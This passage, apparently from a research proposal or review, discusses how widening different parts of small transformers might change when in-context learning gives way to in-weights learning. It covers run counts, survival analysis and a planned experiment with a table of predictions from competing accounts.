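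Forgetting this step could falsely support the shared-space account. In Nguyen and Reddy's reduced model, an unneeded weight would take 400,000 steps to fade instead of 100,000 if only the learning rate were divided by four. If weight decay on the attention layer causes ICL to fade, ICL would last longer in the wider network purely because the weights shrink more slowly.

### Wider heads, more room for labels and images

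If the number of heads stays at eight, widening the embedding from 64 to 256 raises the dimensions per head from 8 to 32. *Tensor Programs V* identifies small heads as a source of noise. In a translation model with 8 dimensions per head, the best setting for attention strength varied erratically and did not carry over to wider models. When the researchers gave every head at least 128 dimensions, the best settings matched across widths. They suggest at least 32 dimensions per head even in a small model, four times as many as the default image-label network has.

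Wider heads can also sharpen the matching that ICL depends on. If a perfect match has an overlap of 1, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.35 in 8 dimensions and 0.18 in 32. Suppose a head's attention score is ten times the overlap. A wrong token with twice the typical overlap then gets about 5% as much attention as the perfect match in the narrow head, and less than 0.2% in the wide one. Training can improve on random directions, so these numbers exaggerate the difference. Still, sharper matching could make ICL more reliable, and so slower to fade, even if the residual stream is just as crowded.

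Widening the embedding from 64 to 256 also enlarges the table of labels from 102,400 numbers to 409,600, because each of the 1,600 labels has its own vector. If these vectors are random, the wrong label most similar to the right one typically has a cosine similarity to it of about 0.4 at width 64 and 0.2 at width 256. The wider network can therefore tell labels apart more easily before it has learned anything about the task. This helps recall from the weights most, because recall has to choose among all 1,600 labels.

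The image encoder in the 2023 experiments ended in a stage with 64 channels. To fill a stream of 256 numbers, the network needs either a wider final stage or an extra matrix that spreads 64 numbers over 256. A wider final stage gives the encoder more weights with which to memorize characters. An extra matrix mostly leaves the image with 64 independent numbers, however wide the stream is. The two options could easily produce different results, and the encoder matters because penalizing its weights made ICL fade less. Using a frozen, pretrained encoder, as Singh and colleagues did in 2025, removes the encoder's training from the comparison.

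### Comparing decline in networks of different sizes

A decline can look slow for reasons that have little to do with how long ICL lasts. Suppose one network peaks at 95% on the ICL test and another at 75%, and both lose ten points over the next 10 million steps. The slopes are equal, but guessing gives 50%, so the first network lost 22% of its above-chance accuracy and the second lost 40%.

Accuracy also changes little early in a decline in ICL. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, the strength of ICL can fall by about a third while the probability that attention alone assigns to the right label drops by less than three percentage points. If a wide network starts with stronger ICL, its accuracy will therefore stay high for longer, even if its ICL weakens as fast as a narrower network's. The loss on the test sequences would show the weakening sooner.

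Some runs end before ICL has faded, as the ordinary 12-layer run of 2025 did. Leaving these runs out would make the average crossover look too early, especially for network sizes that switch slowly. It is better to record them as "later than 50 million steps" and use survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. This gives the median crossover time for any network size at which more than half of the runs have switched.

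The choice of test also matters because a wide network that keeps both strategies could pass the ICL test and fail the flipped-label test. The labels used in the ICL test matter less, since results barely changed when Singh and colleagues replaced 0 and 1 with other pairs such as 15 and 20. In 2025, Singh and colleagues scored these tests using only the two labels in the context, which keeps chance at 50% regardless of how many characters are in the training data. On the in-weights test, chance falls from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 12,800 as the number of characters grows, so its scores aren't directly comparable.

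Comparing crossover times in training steps can also mislead when networks learn at different speeds. If a wide network learns twice as fast, its crossover will come in half the steps, even though ICL lasts for the same share of training. One remedy is to divide the crossover time by the time at which ICL formed. In Bonnaire and colleagues' diffusion models, the corresponding ratio was nearly the same at every width, about 13.

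Researchers can also compare networks at equal training loss, which shows whether they switch strategies at the same point in their progress. However, a wider network can have a lower loss than a narrow one while relying on the same strategy, and any weight penalty has to be left out of the loss. The planned length of training should also be the same for all sizes, because Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the best learning rate falls as training gets longer. Under their rule, training four times as long at the same batch size calls for half the learning rate.

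### How many runs are enough?

Two runs per size are too few if timing depends strongly on the starting weights. Nguyen and Reddy used about 100 runs per context length to measure long-tailed acquisition times. Singh and colleagues found that changing the order of the training data made almost no difference to their 2025 networks, while changing the starting weights shifted the timing, so new runs should differ in their starting weights.

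How many runs are needed depends on how much the crossover times vary. The table gives a rough estimate of the number needed to compare two network sizes, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold. It assumes that the logarithms of the crossover times follow a bell curve, which gives the times themselves a long tail.

| Typical variation between runs of the same network | Runs per size to detect a crossover 1.5 times as late | Runs per size to detect a crossover twice as late |
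|---|---|---|
| About 1.3-fold | 6 | 2 |
| About 1.6-fold | 24 | 9 |
| About 2.7-fold | 96 | 33 |

The smallest figures in the table are too optimistic, because variation is hard to estimate from so few runs. The variation may also differ between sizes. Vyas and colleagues found that the variance in a network's output due to its random initialization is inversely proportional to width. A network of width 64 would then have about four times the variance of one of width 256, so the narrow networks need the most runs.

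### A proposed experiment

One could enlarge the embedding, the heads and the feed-forward layers one at a time, adding the same number of weights each time. No one appears to have run this experiment.

The base network has two layers, an embedding width of 64, eight heads of width 32 and 256 hidden units in each feed-forward layer, which gives about 98,000 weights per layer. The usual rule, embedding width divided by number of heads, would give a head width of only 8. *Tensor Programs V* shows that head width can vary independently of the embedding, so head width stays at 32 while other parts grow. In every arm, the middle network has twice as many weights per layer as the base, and the largest has four times as many.

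| Arm | Embedding width | Heads of width 32 | Feed-forward width | Learning rates to reduce in the largest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 64, 128, 256 | 8 | 256 | Query, key, value, W_K and output weights, divided by 4 |
| Heads | 64 | 8, 20, 44 | 256 | The matrix that combines the heads' outputs, divided by 5.5 |
| Feed-forward | 64 | 8 | 256, 1,024, 2,560 | W_V, divided by 10 |
| Embedding and characters | 64, 128, 256 | 8 | 256 | As in the embedding arm |

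The first three arms use 12,800 characters. The last arm starts there too, but raises the number to 25,600 and 51,200 as the embedding widens. Omniglot can't supply that many even with rotated and mirrored copies, so each character would be a random list of 64 numbers, and each drawing of it would be that list with noise added. This would also remove the image encoder. To keep the room for labels constant, each label would be a list of 64 numbers at every size, and one shared matrix would expand it to the embedding width. A second shared matrix would compress the final vector back to 64 numbers before the network compares it with the labels.

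All networks would use AdamW at a constant learning rate, corrected as in the table, with query and output weights that start at zero. Weight decay would shrink every matrix by the same fraction per step, and it has to be weak because a strong penalty on the whole network can preserve ICL. Pilot runs would need to confirm that ICL rises and then fades in the base network, and that it dominates on flipped labels for a while, since otherwise there is no crossover to measure.

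As a control, networks of each size would also train on sequences that only context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) can solve. With 24 random starts for each of the nine networks, the experiment would need 216 main runs and 216 control runs, all on tiny networks. The similar two-layer network from 2025 switched after about 625,000 steps.

The table gives each account's prediction, in steps, for the crossover in the larger networks compared with the base network. One account is that ICL and CIWL compete for the roles of attention heads.

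| Account | Wider embedding | More heads | Wider feed-forward layers | Wider embedding and more characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-space | Later | No change | No change | Little change, because room and stored pairs grow together |
| Competition for head roles | No change | Later | No change | No change |
| Limited-memorization | Earlier if storage was short | Earlier by a similar amount | Earlier by a similar amount | Little change |
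| Kinetic | Follows the speed in the control runs | Follows the speed in the control runs | Follows the speed in the control runs | Later, unless the larger network memorizes much faster |
| Norm-based | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Complexity, as in Wurgaft and colleagues | Earlier if the price on complexity falls | Earlier if the price on complexity falls | Earlier | Much later, unless the price on complexity falls |
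| Complexity, as in Turnbull and Simon | No change once the network is wide enough | No change once the network is wide enough | No change once the network is wide enough | Later, if the theory carries over from regression |

Matching the number of weights helps test the limited-memorization account. If storage alone sets the crossover, the three ways of adding weights should have roughly the same effect. The base network would be small enough for storage to matter. At the half bit to one bit per weight that Nguyen and colleagues measured, its two layers could hold about 98,000 to 197,000 bits, while storing the labels of 12,800 characters takes about 175,000. The label table adds more room, so the base network could still have plenty of storage.

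The last arm separates the effect of crowding from that of learning speed. In Nguyen and Reddy's experiments, memorization time grew as the number of items to the power 0.7, so four times as many characters should take about 2.6 times as long to memorize. If the larger network learns no faster, the kinetic account predicts that the crossover will come about 2.6 times later. Results from this arm should also be plotted against the number of times the network has seen each character, because at 32 sequences per step a given character is the query once every 400 steps with 12,800 characters and once every 1,600 steps with 51,200.

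If the crossover came later only in the embedding arm, and the wider networks learned CIWL at least as fast in the control runs, the result would favor the shared-space account. Under the kinetic account, the delay would then have to come from something else, such as stronger ICL. One could check this by comparing the networks' losses on the ICL test just after ICL forms.
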